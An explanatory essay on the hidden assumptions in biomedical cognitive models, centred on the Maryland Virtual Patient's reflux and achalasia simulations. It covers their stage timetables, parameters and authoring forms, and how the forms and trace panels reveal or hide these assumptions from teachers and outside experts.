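# Making the assumptions of biomedical cognitive models visible to their users

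## What a medical cognitive model is and what it assumes

A biomedical cognitive model is a computer program that represents how a disease unfolds, how a patient experiences it or how a clinician reasons about it. Medical schools use these models to simulate patients so that students can practise diagnosis and treatment. Researchers also use them to study clinical decisions and to design software that supports clinicians. The developers of each model choose what to represent or leave out, what causes what and how fast events happen, but users rarely see those choices.

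Suppose a medical teacher gives students a simulated patient with gastro-oesophageal reflux disease, in which stomach contents flow back into the gullet (oesophagus) and damage its lining. Without treatment, the patient goes from irritation to inflammation to an erosion, and each stage lasts exactly 160 days. A colleague remarks that real patients do not get worse on a fixed schedule. Rerunning the case will give 160 days every time, but it will not show the teacher who chose that figure or why.

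The 160-day figure comes from a real training simulator, the University of Maryland's Maryland Virtual Patient. *Knowledge-Based Modeling and Simulation of Diseases with Highly Differentiated Clinical Manifestations* (McShane, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2007) gives a schedule in which each stage lasts 160 days for a patient whose oesophagus is in contact with acid for 1.92 hours a day, and 40 days for one at 5.28 hours. The physicians on the team regarded the link between acid exposure and the speed of progression as fundamental to the disease, and saw no practical or teaching reason to let case writers override it. This explains why the link is locked, but not why the figure is 160 rather than 300. The explanation also appears in the proceedings of a conference on artificial intelligence, where few medical teachers will look.

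### The basic terms

A cognitive model is a computer model of how people understand or reason about something. The simplest medical examples model decisions. *A Simulated Physiological/Cognitive “Double Agent”* (Nirenburg, McShane and Beale) describes a simulated patient that sees a doctor once its symptoms exceed its tolerance, or once a tolerable symptom has lasted six months. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) models the clinician instead. Its "domino" model starts from a belief (Joan Smith is losing weight fast, for no obvious reason), which leads to a goal (find the cause), then to options (the possible physical and psychological causes) and then to a commitment, stored with the reasons for it.

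The word "cognitive" fits a model of a disease less well, because a disease does not involve reasoning. *Revealing the Conceptual Substrate of Biomedical Cognitive Models to the Wider Community*, by McShane, Jarrell and colleagues, gives the Maryland group's justification, which is that their disease models reflect the mental models of practising physicians. If so, the 160 days primarily describe how certain physicians think of reflux disease, and only indirectly describe the disease itself. The "conceptual substrate" of the title is the set of concepts, causal links, stages and fixed values on which a working model rests, as distinct from its program code.

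A conceptual model explicitly describes the things, properties, events and relations assumed to exist in a system's domain. For reflux disease, it might be a page stating that a ring of muscle closes the lower end of the oesophagus, that the ring has a resting pressure, and that low pressure lets acid up. An ontology is a formal, machine-readable inventory of such concepts. In it, the ring of muscle becomes an entry called "lower oesophageal sphincter", with a pressure that a program can look up. Biomedical usage is looser. *War of Ontology Worlds* points out that experts apply the word to anything from a plain list of procedure codes, through a hierarchy such as the International Classification of Diseases, to a formal system with rules of inference. A list of codes contains no causes, so it is worth asking which kind of ontology a developer means.

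A script is a stored description of a typical sequence of events, with their conditions and effects, that a simulator can run. One line of a reflux script might end the preclinical stage and begin inflammation when irritation of the lining reaches 100 per cent.

In an authored model, people deliberately wrote the content, as the Maryland team did with reflux disease. In a statistical learner, the behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. For example, in *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, Cook, Overgaard and colleagues simulate the conversation between clinician and patient with language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text. Commercial products can mix the two approaches. Tech Brew (2025) describes a teaching tool from the publisher McGraw Hill in which people wrote everything the patient says, and AI only interprets the student's questions.

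Models fitted to data also depend on human choices. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of metabolic risk factors on the natural course of gastro-oesophageal reflux disease*, used repeated endoscopies (camera examinations of the gullet) of 3,669 people in Taiwan to estimate how fast the disease worsens and heals. The researchers estimated most of the rates from the data, but they chose the three states a person could move between. They also set one rate, recovery from severe damage, to zero because nobody in the severe group, which had 17 people at the first examination, had recovered.

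Research communities use "conceptual model" differently. In simulation research, Robinson (2010), in *Conceptual Modelling*, defines it as a description of a simulation, independent of any particular software, that covers its objectives, inputs, outputs, content, assumptions and simplifications. In information systems, the field that designs databases and business software, it more often means a description of the entities in a domain and the relations between them, which is close to the sense given above. Wilsdorf, Haack and Uhrmacher (2020), in *Conceptual Models in Simulation Studies*, find no agreed definition in simulation, though they see wide agreement in software engineering. Thalheim (2018), writing from the information-systems side in *Conceptual Model Notions*, sees no such agreement in that field after more than 40 years. Simulation researchers usefully list assumptions as part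 of the conceptual model, and Wilsdorf and colleagues also link each assumption to the data or literature behind it.

### Five kinds of assumption

An assumption, in the broad sense used here, is anything a model takes as given that someone could have chosen differently. Robinson uses the word more narrowly, for beliefs about what the modeller does not know, and calls deliberate shortcuts "simplifications". When Robinson's team modelled a planned outpatient building in Birmingham to estimate how many consulting rooms it needed, the consultation times were assumptions, since nobody had specifically timed them, and the unlimited supply of staff was a simplification. Modellers have good reason to separate the two, but the broad sense covers both because either can mislead a user, who usually cannot tell them apart from the finished program alone.

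It helps to sort assumptions by the question each one answers.

Before a simulation can run, the modeller has to decide which concepts exist, such as whether reflux disease is one disease or several. Physicians disagree about this. *Gastroesophageal Reflux Disease*, a review of its treatment, describes two views. In the older view, the disease is a spectrum, and a patient can move along it from mild to severe. In the newer view, there are three separate disorders (reflux without erosion, reflux with erosion, and Barrett's oesophagus, a precancerous change in the lining), and patients seldom move from one to another. Recent data are compatible with both views. *Natural history of Barrett's esophagus over a 10-year period*, which followed 9,741 people in Japan for a median of 8.8 years, found no change in most of them, but more progression among those with reflux damage. The Maryland team's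 model combines the two views. Its patients move through stages, as on a spectrum, but an inborn predisposition determines how far each one can progress.

A model's structure is its set of assumptions about what causes what. In the Maryland reflux model, acid exposure alone determines how fast untreated disease progresses. Lee and colleagues found that being male, smoking and having metabolic syndrome (a cluster of signs such as a large waist, high blood pressure and high blood sugar) each made the disease more likely to worsen. These factors may do harm by raising acid exposure, in which case the two accounts are compatible. If they act in some other way, the Maryland model is missing a cause.

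*Which parameters are fixed, and which can vary?* The 160 days are one parameter. A less conspicuous one is daily acid exposure, which is exactly one hour for every simulated patient on effective medication because the team decided that varying it would teach students nothing. Some developers publish which parameters users can change. The documentation for Pulse, a physiology simulator from the software company Kitware, sorts patient characteristics into those the user must set, may set and cannot change.

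A model's scope is also an assumption, because its builders decide what to leave out. The Maryland reflux model omits a rare form of the disease in which the reflux is not acid, which the 2007 paper mentions in a footnote. Pulse accepts patients aged 18 to 65 and has no paediatric or geriatric modelling. Nirenburg and colleagues give three reasons for modelling only what the task requires: a complete physiology would cost too much, it would contain detail that no student needs, and many of the processes are not understood. These are good reasons, but omissions are the hardest assumptions for a user to notice, since a missing disease produces no odd value on the screen.

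*Whose knowledge did the builders use?* *Cognitive Modeling for Clinical Medicine* (Nirenburg and McShane, 2009) describes how physicians work with knowledge engineers, who turn expertise into machine-readable form. The engineers help physicians pick out the most relevant part of what they know, put it in concrete terms and hypothesise about things nobody can currently know, such as the course of a disease before symptoms appear. The paper describes the results as "very different from anything physicians themselves have ever encountered", and different from anything in the medical literature. This makes the model hard to check against a textbook, so readers need to know who the physicians were and which parts were guesses.

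A single number can involve several of these kinds. The 160 days are a parameter, but they make sense only under the structural assumption that acid sets the pace, and they come from the judgement of a few physicians in Maryland. Someone who objects to the number may really be objecting to that assumption or to the physicians' judgement.

### Access, explanation, understanding and correctness

Suppose the builders now open the model up. "Open" could mean that users can access the model's content, that they get an explanation of one output, or that they understand what they are reading. It is also easily mistaken for a claim that the model is correct. People often confuse these meanings, and the reflux case shows how one can be true without the others.

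A teacher who has the full table of stage lengths may still need the patients' histories to explain a result. For example, two simulated patients have the same baseline severity, but an endoscopy on day 340 shows an erosion in one and only inflammation in the other. The patient with the erosion drinks a lot of coffee and is sensitive to it. This shortened each of her stages from 180 days to 160, so her erosion began on day 320, while the other patient's will begin on day 360.

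Next, suppose the program reports that cause in its own terms, as caffeine moving the patient's "GERD level" from 9 to 8. (GERD is the American abbreviation for the disease.) The explanation is accurate, but a teacher new to the model could easily take the drop for an improvement, and would then have the explanation without understanding it. A lower number on this scale means worse disease, because the builders matched the levels to the resting pressure of the sphincter, and a weak sphincter has a low pressure.

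A gastroenterologist could understand every part of the model and still doubt that it is right. In the Maryland model, damage never heals without medication if the patient's baseline severity already counts as disease. Lee and colleagues found mild erosive damage in 586 people at the first endoscopy, and in 249 of them (42.5 per cent) it had gone by the second, roughly a year and a half later. Short courses of acid-suppressing drugs explain part of this. When the researchers excluded the intervals that followed such treatment, the healing rate fell from 0.481 to 0.346 per person per year but remained well above zero.

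This is not a clean refutation, because the Taiwanese subjects came from a voluntary health-check programme and only 11.3 per cent of them reported reflux symptoms, whereas the Maryland team defined the disease as a symptomatic condition. But evidence from patients with diagnosed reflux disease also suggests a slower course than the simulator's. *Current Advances in the Diagnosis and Treatment of Nonerosive Reflux Disease* cites a study of 2,306 such patients, followed for seven years on average, in which 11 per cent got worse. Medication may have kept some of the others from getting worse. A teacher might reasonably keep the simulator's fast, one-way progression because it makes a clearer lesson, but a clinician should not base a prognosis on it.

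A program whose workings are hidden could in principle be right about every patient. *Model Transparency and Validation*, a task force report from two professional societies concerned with health economics and medical decisions, distinguishes two main ways to build trust in a model: transparency, which lets outsiders inspect how it was built, and validation, which compares its results with what happens in the world. Only experiments with users can show whether either one produces calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises when a system is right and falls when it is wrong.

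### Who needs to see what

Someone who writes simulated cases creates a new patient by filling in a form. This person mostly needs to know which parameter values can change, within what limits, and which other values will change with them.

The teacher who runs the case needs to know the model's fixed values and omissions in order to tell a student who is surprised by the patient whether the surprise reflects the disease or a quirk of the software. In the Maryland system, according to Nirenburg and McShane, only developers see a simulated patient's real profile, but a teacher may choose to have it revealed to students. Hiding facts about one patient makes sense because a student who can read off the diagnosis has nothing to work out, but that does not justify hiding how the model treats the disease in general.

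A clinician who consults a model about a patient is concerned more narrowly with whether the model applies to that patient and what produced this particular output. If the patient is 80, the age limit in Pulse matters more than any of its equations.

An outside specialist, such as a gastroenterologist at another hospital, needs to know how a model is structured and where its content comes from, in enough detail to disagree with either. The Maryland group set out to reveal its conceptual substrate partly for such readers, so that experts could assess the core tenets of the contributing physicians' mental models as well as the behaviour of the simulated patients.

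Patients need the least detail about how a model works, but they have a stake in how it represents people like them. In the decision model of Nirenburg and colleagues, a simulated patient with enough trust, suggestibility and courage agrees to any procedure without question, while a "cowardly" one asks about risks and side effects. A panel of physicians might overlook the word "cowardly", but a patient who has asked those questions before an operation would probably want it changed.

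## How a disease model encodes its assumptions

Medical students rarely manage one patient over months or years. Nirenburg and McShane add that students may never meet some of the diseases they have to study, and that teachers have too little time for each student. The Maryland Virtual Patient is meant to fill these gaps. A student interviews the simulated patient, orders tests, prescribes a treatment, moves the clock forward and sees what happened. A student who orders the wrong operation then has to look after a sicker patient.

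This freedom to make mistakes explains much of the design. Writers cannot prepare a response for every operation at every point in a disease, so the team modelled the patient's body and let the program work out the consequences. By 2007 the simulator covered six diseases of the oesophagus. *A Cognitive Architecture for Simulating Bodies and Minds* (McShane, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2011) still described it as a prototype under development.

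### One set of concepts for body and mind

The simulator uses a single ontology for everything from swallowing to conversation. *A Unified Ontological-Semantic Substrate for Physiological Simulation and Cognitive Modeling* (Nirenburg, McShane and Beale, 2009) puts its size at about 9,500 concepts, with an average of 16 properties each. The team added only several hundred of these concepts for the medical project. Work on the ontology began in the early 1980s, to help computers process human language, and the team extended it to medicine because reusing one set of concepts took less work than building several. A gastroenterologist who examines the reflux model is therefore also examining general concepts of objects and events that language researchers chose for other reasons.

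The team looked for ready-made medical concepts in two vocabularies from the US National Library of Medicine, the Medical Subject Headings and the much larger Metathesaurus, but decided against importing either. More than 14,000 concepts appeared in the hierarchy as their own parents, and the team's physicians found the content too noisy to help. The Foundational Model of Anatomy was a useful guide to the parts of the body, but the physicians disagreed with some of its developers' decisions, so even a simulated patient's anatomy involves choices on which experts differ.

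The ontology describes things in general. Facts about one simulated patient, such as her sphincter pressure on a given day, go into a separate "fact repository".

Scripts are part of the ontology. The script for swallowing has two phases, which break down into dozens of smaller steps with their own conditions and effects. In one step, the tongue moves food from the mouth to the throat in 0.08 seconds. Later, a loop passes the food down the oesophagus segment by segment, unless something blocks it. The project's patent application, *Techniques for Implementing Virtual Persons in a System to Train Medical Personnel* (2008), explains that engineers can expand any step into smaller ones or leave it as a stub, depending on current medical knowledge and the physicians' priorities. A student watching the patient swallow cannot tell which steps are stubs.

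The simulated patient has a body and a mind, and both use these concepts. The body contains values such as sphincter pressure, while the mind contains symptoms, memories and traits such as courage. Little information passes between them. When certain values in the body leave their set range, the program records a symptom in the mind, such as heartburn, but not necessarily its cause. The symptom triggers the goal of being healthy. In 2009 the program had two plans for reaching that goal: see a doctor or do nothing.

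The mind has its own assumptions, and some of them are simple arithmetic. Nirenburg and colleagues give this formula for how much a procedure hurts a particular patient:

personal pain = (2 − tolerance of symptoms − physiological resistance) × typical pain

Both traits run from 0 to 1. A patient who scores 0.5 on both feels the typical amount of pain, one who scores 0 on both feels twice that, and one who scores 1 on both feels none. If a teacher notices that a patient is unusually stoical during a painful procedure, this subtraction may be the reason.

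### Causes and clocks

The team used two methods to make a simulated disease progress. One is a causal chain, a sequence of physiological causes and effects. The other is a temporal bridge, a rule that sets a value according to how much time has passed, because the cause is unknown or unnecessary for the simulation. In the 2007 paper on the reflux model, McShane and colleagues give the general form of a bridge: if an untreated disease has reached day 240, property x has the value y.

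The achalasia model relies mainly on bridges. In this disease, the lower oesophageal sphincter loses the nerve cells that relax it, so it stays tight and food has trouble reaching the stomach. The patent application describes the disease with a five-point timeline and a table of the patient's physiology and symptoms at each point. The case writer decides when the patient reaches each point, and the program fills in the values between points.

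The achalasia model does contain some causes. Only one value, the ratio of contracting to relaxing nerve cells in the sphincter, moves directly with the clock. The sphincter's pressure, the width of the lower oesophagus and many other values depend on that ratio. (According to the application, the ratio of contracting to relaxing cells falls as the disease advances. This looks like a slip, because losing relaxing cells would make it rise.)

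Achalasia advances faster in some patients than in others, but doctors did not know what sets its pace. McShane and colleagues therefore had no physiological variable from which to calculate the difference, so they made the disease advance with time and let case writers enter the length of each stage. For reflux disease, they could calculate the pace from daily exposure to acid.

A fixed timetable is also less of a problem in achalasia, because nothing the student does can change the pace of the disease. Nirenburg and colleagues describe it as impossible to reverse or slow, and unaffected by lifestyle. In reflux disease, a student can change the pace by persuading the patient to give up coffee, prescribing a drug or ordering an operation, and a fixed timetable would need a new version for each intervention. In the 2011 paper, the team states a general preference for causal chains where the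 medical causes are known, because they keep the simulation realistic in situations that nobody planned.

Students can treat achalasia, so the disease's course in the model can't depend on time alone. The three treatments are injections of botulinum toxin, stretching the sphincter with a balloon, and Heller myotomy, an operation that cuts the sphincter. In their 2008 paper on revealing the models, McShane and colleagues explain that each treatment can fail, work permanently or work temporarily. If it works temporarily, the case writer enters the sphincter pressure one month, one year and five years later. Most other values then depend on the pressure, as they did before treatment, but the width of the oesophagus and the strength of its contractions never recover.

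The same paper classifies the six diseases as causal or temporal. The causal class contains reflux disease and two related conditions. The temporal class contains achalasia, scleroderma of the oesophagus (a hardening of its tissue) and Zenker's diverticulum (a pouch that forms near its upper end). The classes are not fully separate, because in the reflux model the causal chain determines how long each stage lasts, and the damage then progresses with time, as it does in achalasia.

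### From the sphincter to the length of a stage

The reflux model starts with two possible faults in the sphincter. Its resting pressure may be too low, which the team defined as below 10 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), or its brief relaxations may be too frequent or too long. Either fault lets more acid into the oesophagus. The fault may come from a predisposition, from habits such as consuming caffeine, chocolate or fatty food, from another disease, or from an operation.

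The team invented the GERD level to avoid modelling the two faults separately. For a patient with low resting pressure, the level is that pressure in mmHg. For a patient whose sphincter relaxes too often, it is the resting pressure that would expose her to the same amount of acid. The disease therefore progresses at the same rate in any two patients at level 1, even though they may have different faults. Doctors cannot measure the GERD level of a real patient whose sphincter relaxes too often, because the number exists only in the model.

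Habits lower a sensitive patient by one level for as long as they continue. If her baseline is level 10, which is healthy, the habits are enough to start the disease, and giving them up is enough to heal it. If her baseline is lower, giving them up only slows the disease.

The program then looks up the level in a table. These are the rows that McShane and colleagues printed for an untreated patient, with their two tables combined:

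| GERD level | Time in reflux per day | Length of each stage | DeMeester score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 hours (5%) | no disease | 10 |
| 9 | 1.56 hours (6.5%) | 180 days | 20 |
| 8 | 1.92 hours (8%) | 160 days | 25 |
| 1 | 5.28 hours (22%) | 40 days | 80 |
| 0 | 6.0 hours (25%) | 30 days | 120 |

The DeMeester score summarises several measurements that doctors take when they monitor acid in the oesophagus. The student sees it as a test result.

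In this model only acid does damage, so the program converts time in reflux into time in acid reflux. The two are equal unless the patient takes effective medication, which reduces time in acid reflux to the fixed one hour a day. That is less than the 1.2 hours of a healthy patient at level 10, so she starts to heal. If she takes only some of her doses, the program can switch her between healing and getting worse with each dose she takes or misses.

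Time in acid reflux determines how long each stage of the disease lasts. The number of stages depends on which of six tracks the patient is on. The mildest track ends in inflammation. Three others end in erosions, ulcers, or a peptic stricture, a narrowing of the oesophagus. The last two lead to Barrett's oesophagus, and one of them continues to cancer. The case writer chooses the track, which represents an inborn predisposition. McShane and colleagues note that nobody has found a biological marker for this predisposition, and they describe values of this kind as bridges over gaps in knowledge, such as undiscovered genetic influences. A model in the "causal" class therefore relies on a bridge to determine whether the patient can ever get cancer, one of the most important facts about her.

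The track that ends in erosions has three stages. The table shows the patient's condition at the end of each stage, with default symptom values and their permitted ranges in brackets.

| | Preclinical | Inflammation | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | irritation rises from 0 to 100% | lining thins from 1 mm to 0 | an erosion deepens to 0.5 mm |
| Heartburn severity (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.4 (0.3–0.5) | 0.7 (0.6–0.8) |
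| Heartburn, times per day | 0 | 4 (3–5) | 7 (6–8) |
| Regurgitation, times per week | 0 | 4 (3–5) | 7 (6–8) |

Within a stage, every value moves in a straight line:

v(t) = v_start + (v_end − v_start)·t/T

Here t is the number of days since the stage began and T is the length of the stage. When the last value reaches its end point, the erosion stops deepening, because this patient is not predisposed to ulcers.

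### One patient on day 240

Suppose the coffee drinker from the previous section is on this track and takes no medication. Coffee keeps her at level 8 instead of 9, so each stage lasts 160 days. On day 240 she is 80 days into the inflammation stage, which is halfway. The lining of her oesophagus, which started at 1 mm, is 1 + (0 − 1) × 80/160 = 0.5 mm thick. With default symptoms, her heartburn has a severity of 0.4 × 80/160 = 0.2 and comes twice a day.

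In a run without the coffee, the same patient stays at level 9 and her stages last 180 days, so on day 240 she is only 60 days into inflammation, a third of the way through. Her lining is about 0.67 mm thick and her heartburn severity is about 0.13.

| Day 240 | With the habit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective GERD level | 8 | 9 |
| Acid exposure per day | 1.92 hours | 1.56 hours |
| Days into inflammation | 80 of 160 | 60 of 180 |
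| Thickness of lining | 0.5 mm | about 0.67 mm |
| Heartburn severity | 0.2 | about 0.13 |

The two runs use the same track, the same stages and the same straight-line rule. They differ because of one assumption, that bad habits lower a sensitive patient by one level. In the table, that drop means about 22 more minutes of acid a day and 20 fewer days per stage. The gap would have been wider if the builders had set the drop at two levels, and there would have been no gap if the case writer had made the patient insensitive to coffee.

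The straight line affects the size of the gap but does not cause it. McShane and colleagues say that other functions would work too. If the total loss grew with the square of the time elapsed, the lining would thin slowly at first and faster later. On day 240 the coffee drinker would have 0.75 mm left and the other patient about 0.89 mm. Each would still lose her whole lining on the same day, so a teacher who compared only the ends of the stages could not tell which curve the builders had chosen.

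This small difference in the body can also change what the patient does. Suppose her tolerance for symptoms is 0.15, and the rule that Nirenburg and colleagues published for a first visit to the doctor in achalasia also applies here. Her heartburn passes 0.15 on day 220 with the coffee and around day 248 without it. On day 240, only the version of the patient with the coffee has been to the doctor.

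### The operation that causes reflux disease

A Heller myotomy makes sense for achalasia, where the sphincter is too tight. The program lets a student order one for any patient, including one with a healthy oesophagus. That patient will usually then develop reflux disease, although no rule in the program links the operation to the disease.

The patient's profile doesn't specify how she responds to the operation, because no case writer expected anyone to order it. The program therefore uses a default from the ontology and lowers her resting sphincter pressure to 2 mmHg, which is well under 10 and puts her at level 2. Acid now reaches her oesophagus for several hours a day, almost as long as at level 1, and the preclinical stage begins. Nobody has chosen a track for her, so the simulator assigns her predispositions itself. Some weeks later she has heartburn from a new disease, which the student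 now has to treat.

The best argument for causal chains is that the builders got a realistic complication here without having to foresee it. But the complication still depends on a default value that someone chose. Level 10 covers pressures from 10 to 15 mmHg, so if the default had been 12 instead of 2, the same chain would have left the patient healthy. A user who knew only that no rule specifies the complication might mistake it for a discovery about the body.

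In their 2011 paper, McShane and colleagues simulate four histories of one achalasia patient: no treatment, botulinum toxin in month 26, a myotomy in month 34, and toxin in month 22 followed by the balloon in month 36. The patient gets heartburn after the myotomy, which is a little surprising because a footnote in the 2007 paper rules out reflux disease arising this way in achalasia patients, whose sphincter pressure could rise again. The team may have revised the model between the two papers, or the heartburn may not amount to reflux disease.

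### The assumptions, kind by kind

The five kinds of assumption from the previous section all occur in both models.

| Kind | Reflux disease | Achalasia |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Two sphincter faults share one scale of severity; the disease has six tracks | The disease has a set number of stages |
| Structure | Acid exposure sets the pace; damage and symptoms advance together | Time drives the loss of nerve cells, which drives sphincter pressure |
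| Fixed and variable values | One hour of acid a day on effective medication; one level for bad habits | Width and contractions of the oesophagus never recover; case writers set the stage lengths |
| Scope | No non-acid reflux; in 2007, no anti-reflux surgery | Three treatments; no way to slow the disease |
| Source | Maryland physicians, who had to guess at the stage before symptoms | The same group, with clinical observations in place of unknown causes |

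The model greatly simplifies treatment by having every effective drug reduce acid exposure to one hour. A patient at level 9 starts with 1.56 hours of exposure and a patient at level 0 starts with 6, but an effective drug brings both to the same one hour. Severity affects only whether a drug works. At level 5, a proton-pump inhibitor (a strong acid-suppressing drug) typically works if the patient takes it twice a day, whereas the weaker H2 blockers typically do not. A student can learn which drug to try, but will not see a patient who gets worse more slowly because a drug halved their acid exposure.

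Leaving out non-acid reflux has a similar effect on diagnosis. When a real patient still has symptoms on a drug that suppresses acid well, a doctor may suspect non-acid reflux. That explanation is never right in the simulator, so a student who keeps seeing such patients there will learn to suspect the drug or missed doses instead.

Other omissions are harder to find because no footnote mentions them. A summary of the disease's mechanisms, also titled *Gastroesophageal Reflux Disease*, comes from the Monarch Initiative, a project that compiles data on diseases. It gives the same main cause as the Maryland team, a weak or relaxing sphincter, but adds that some patients are slow to clear acid from the oesophagus and some have unusually sensitive nerves there. Slow clearance might fit into the Maryland model as extra hours of exposure, although the GERD level has no term for it. Nerve sensitivity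 fits badly because, on the track that ends in erosions, heartburn cannot exceed 0.5 by the end of the inflammation stage, so a patient with slight damage and severe pain is outside the permitted range.

The first trial of the simulator could not have exposed these assumptions. Forty second- and third-year medical students used it over six hours. McShane and colleagues report that the students worked through cases much as clinicians do, treated their decisions as if they had real consequences, and came to appreciate watching a patient over time as a way of making a diagnosis. These results are encouraging for a teaching tool, but students at that stage don't know enough to judge whether inflammation should take longer than 160 days, and what they learned about watching a patient over time was based on the timetable the builders had chosen.

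## How the system shows its model to outside readers

A practising gastroenterologist could judge whether inflammation should take longer than 160 days, but only if they knew that the simulator uses that figure. Few simulators of the time let outsiders check such assumptions. Nirenburg and McShane point out in their 2009 overview that many virtual patients were branching stories. The writer had decided every outcome in advance, so there was no disease model to inspect. The makers of a more sophisticated simulator of trauma patients kept its data structures and content proprietary.

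In 2008, McShane and colleagues proposed letting outsiders inspect the Maryland models through a tool the team already had. Case writers create a simulated patient by filling in a form for the disease, which sets out the stages, values and limits they have to work with. A physician who reads the form without filling it in therefore gets a summary of the disease model. The team invited outside physicians and researchers to read the forms this way and to suggest changes based on other opinions or new findings.

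The form has an advantage over a separate manual because the simulator runs on the values in it, so readers see the numbers actually in use. A sceptical physician can also build a patient and see what happens, since Nirenburg and McShane report that creating a patient takes a few minutes, compared with estimates of hundreds of hours of work for a scripted case.

### Reading the form

The form for achalasia, the disease in which the lower sphincter stays too tight, begins with the patient's name, age, gender, weight and race. A table then gives values for the patient's physiology and symptoms at each stage of the disease. Grey cells contain values that are the same for every patient. The case writer can change the values in orange cells, and resting the pointer on one of these cells shows the permitted range.

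A grey cell marks a fixed value, which a physician could easily mistake for a settled medical fact. The team made a value variable if the simulation needed it to change (because a drug acts on it, for example) or if differences between patients would teach students something, and fixed the rest. A grey cell may therefore contain a value that is constant across patients or one that varies in life but would not help the lesson. McShane and colleagues acknowledge that another application might need more of these values to vary, and say that the simulation engine would not have to change.

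The ranges behind the orange cells also involve judgement. In their 2007 paper on reflux disease, McShane and colleagues use the example of a patient called Beatrice Thompson, whose disease leads to erosions. Her case writer could set the severity of her heartburn at the end of the erosion stage no higher than 0.8. Users can see that limit by hovering over the cell, but they can't see whether it comes from what physicians see in patients or from the wish to keep the disease recognisable to students.

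Scrollable blue boxes next to the cells contain explanatory text that newcomers can read and experienced case writers can ignore. McShane and colleagues describe this as progressive disclosure, a screen design that shows the essentials at once and keeps the detail available for anyone who wants it.

These boxes contain much of the model, including which values depend on which others and which ones recover after a successful treatment. The teacher in the first section who mistook a drop from GERD level 9 to level 8 for an improvement could learn from the text in the reflux form why a lower number means worse disease. But the teacher would have to scroll to the explanation, and the team itself describes the text as quite long.

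A separate part of the achalasia form covers the three treatments. In McShane and colleagues' example, botulinum toxin fails, the balloon works temporarily and the operation works permanently. The other cells for the toxin fade because a failed treatment needs no further settings. For the balloon, the user enters the later sphincter pressures, which determine the rate of relapse.

The form takes pressure as an input here, although in the model pressure depends on the ratio of two kinds of nerve cell. The team chose pressure because clinicians find it easier to reason with, but a physician who read only the treatment section might think the model starts from pressure.

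The same section also makes plain the assumption that the case writer decides in advance whether an achalasia treatment will succeed, rather than the simulator working it out from the patient's physiology. A teacher who knows this will be slower to let a class conclude from one patient that surgery is better than balloon dilation.

### A reader picks GERD level 7

Suppose a gastroenterologist at another hospital opens the reflux form. The top of the form lists the six tracks the disease can follow. She picks the one that ends in erosions, and the form sets the values that go with it. She then sets the GERD level to 7, as in McShane and colleagues' example, and the form fills in the length of each stage and the patient's total time in reflux per day.

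The form gives her exact values for level 7, which the printed tables in the 2007 paper skip. From the nearest rows, she might have guessed at stages of about 140 days and somewhat over two hours of reflux a day.

If she tries level 8 and then level 6, both figures change together each time. After a few attempts, she has found one of the model's main structural assumptions without reading any code: an untreated simulated patient cannot have both heavy reflux and a slow disease. If she has treated patients like that, she can object to this specific assumption.

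The reader still doesn't know why level 7 goes with those figures. The explanatory passage that McShane and colleagues reproduce defines the GERD level and describes its effects, but cites no study, patient data or physician. The Maryland physicians had to guess at the course of the disease before symptoms appear, yet the form shows the length of that stage just as it does the others, so she can't tell whether a figure is a measurement or an educated guess.

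| Part of the model | What the form shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Course of the disease | Tracks, stages and values at each stage | The scripts that move a patient through them |
| Pace of reflux disease | Stage length and reflux time for each level | The evidence for those figures |
| Differences between patients | Fixed values, variable values and permitted ranges | The reason for each limit |
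| Treatment | Outcomes of the expected treatments | Defaults for treatments nobody expected |
| The patient's decisions | Traits such as courage and tolerance of symptoms | The rules that turn traits into decisions |
| Software | Text on how the program interprets the values | The simulation code |

The team left out some of this on purpose, because the form was supposed to explain the case writer's choices without repeating medical textbooks or describing how the simulation engine works. Omitting the code is reasonable, since a physician can question the pace of a disease without it. The missing evidence matters more, because the team wanted experts to assess the beliefs of the physicians behind the model. An outside expert can see what those physicians concluded, but the form doesn't include the evidence she would need to settle a disagreement with them.

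A form for case writers has fields for the values they choose, so it can leave out an important default that nobody needs to set. For example, the size of the drop in sphincter pressure after a mistaken Heller myotomy comes from a default in the ontology. The gastroenterologist could read every box on the form and learn about the drop only by ordering the operation and watching the result.

### Watching one patient

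The Maryland team's simulator also had "under-the-hood panels", windows that displayed traces, or running records, of what the program was doing during a simulation. *Explaining Explaining*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, describes separate traces for the simulated patient's physiology, the symptoms it felt, its thoughts, the facts it had learned and its interpretation of what the user typed. The team designed the panels to earn the trust of medical educators, who would decide whether to teach with the system.

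In 2024 the group demonstrated newer panels on two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, that search a flat for lost keys. The robots reason in formal concepts, and the panels display this reasoning in English. The panels omit functions controlled by machine learning, such as the robots' movements. The group considers these functions unexplainable.

The case of Michael Wu, an achalasia patient, shows what a trace can add to a form. Nirenburg and colleagues' 2008 "double agent" paper prints his profile and then narrates one run of his case step by step. The narrative covers similar events to a set of panels, though in a different format. The case writer gave him five stages lasting seven, seven, eight, eight and nine months, a symptom tolerance of 0.4 and little trust in doctors (0.2 out of 1).

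Mr Wu first sees the doctor on day 361, because he has difficulty swallowing. His profile does not give that date. He had no symptoms during his first seven months, or about 213 days, so by day 361 he had felt them for 148 days at most. That is too short for the six-month rule on tolerable symptoms to apply, so a symptom must have exceeded his limit of 0.4. Readers need the profile, the published rule and some arithmetic to work this out. A trace of his thoughts could record which condition he met.

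Later in the run, the student recommends an endoscopy, and Mr Wu asks about the risks before he agrees. When the student recommends another one four months later, Mr Wu agrees immediately, because the program reuses his earlier decision and skips the steps for weighing up a test. This would surprise a reader of his profile, which shows that he has little trust in doctors. The run therefore exposes a structural assumption about how patients decide, and a physician whose patients have refused to repeat an unpleasant test may well want to dispute it.

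The run reveals less about treatment. The student diagnoses achalasia and recommends a myotomy, and a month after the operation Mr Wu has no symptoms. Someone who watched only the run would not know that his case writer had set the operation to work permanently and the toxin to wear off over 12 months. Just before the diagnosis, a test measures his sphincter pressure at 53. The result alone cannot show whether every patient has that pressure at the same point in the disease or only Mr Wu does. The form shows that kind of distinction by the colour of a cell.

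The form is a better guide than a trace to the concepts in a model and to which values can vary, because it sets out the alternatives side by side. A trace is better for showing which cause or rule produced an event, and it can reveal a default that has no field on the form. But a trace covers only one history. Nirenburg and colleagues mention dozens of interesting paths through Mr Wu's case alone, and a reader who watched one of them would miss any assumption that mattered only in the others.

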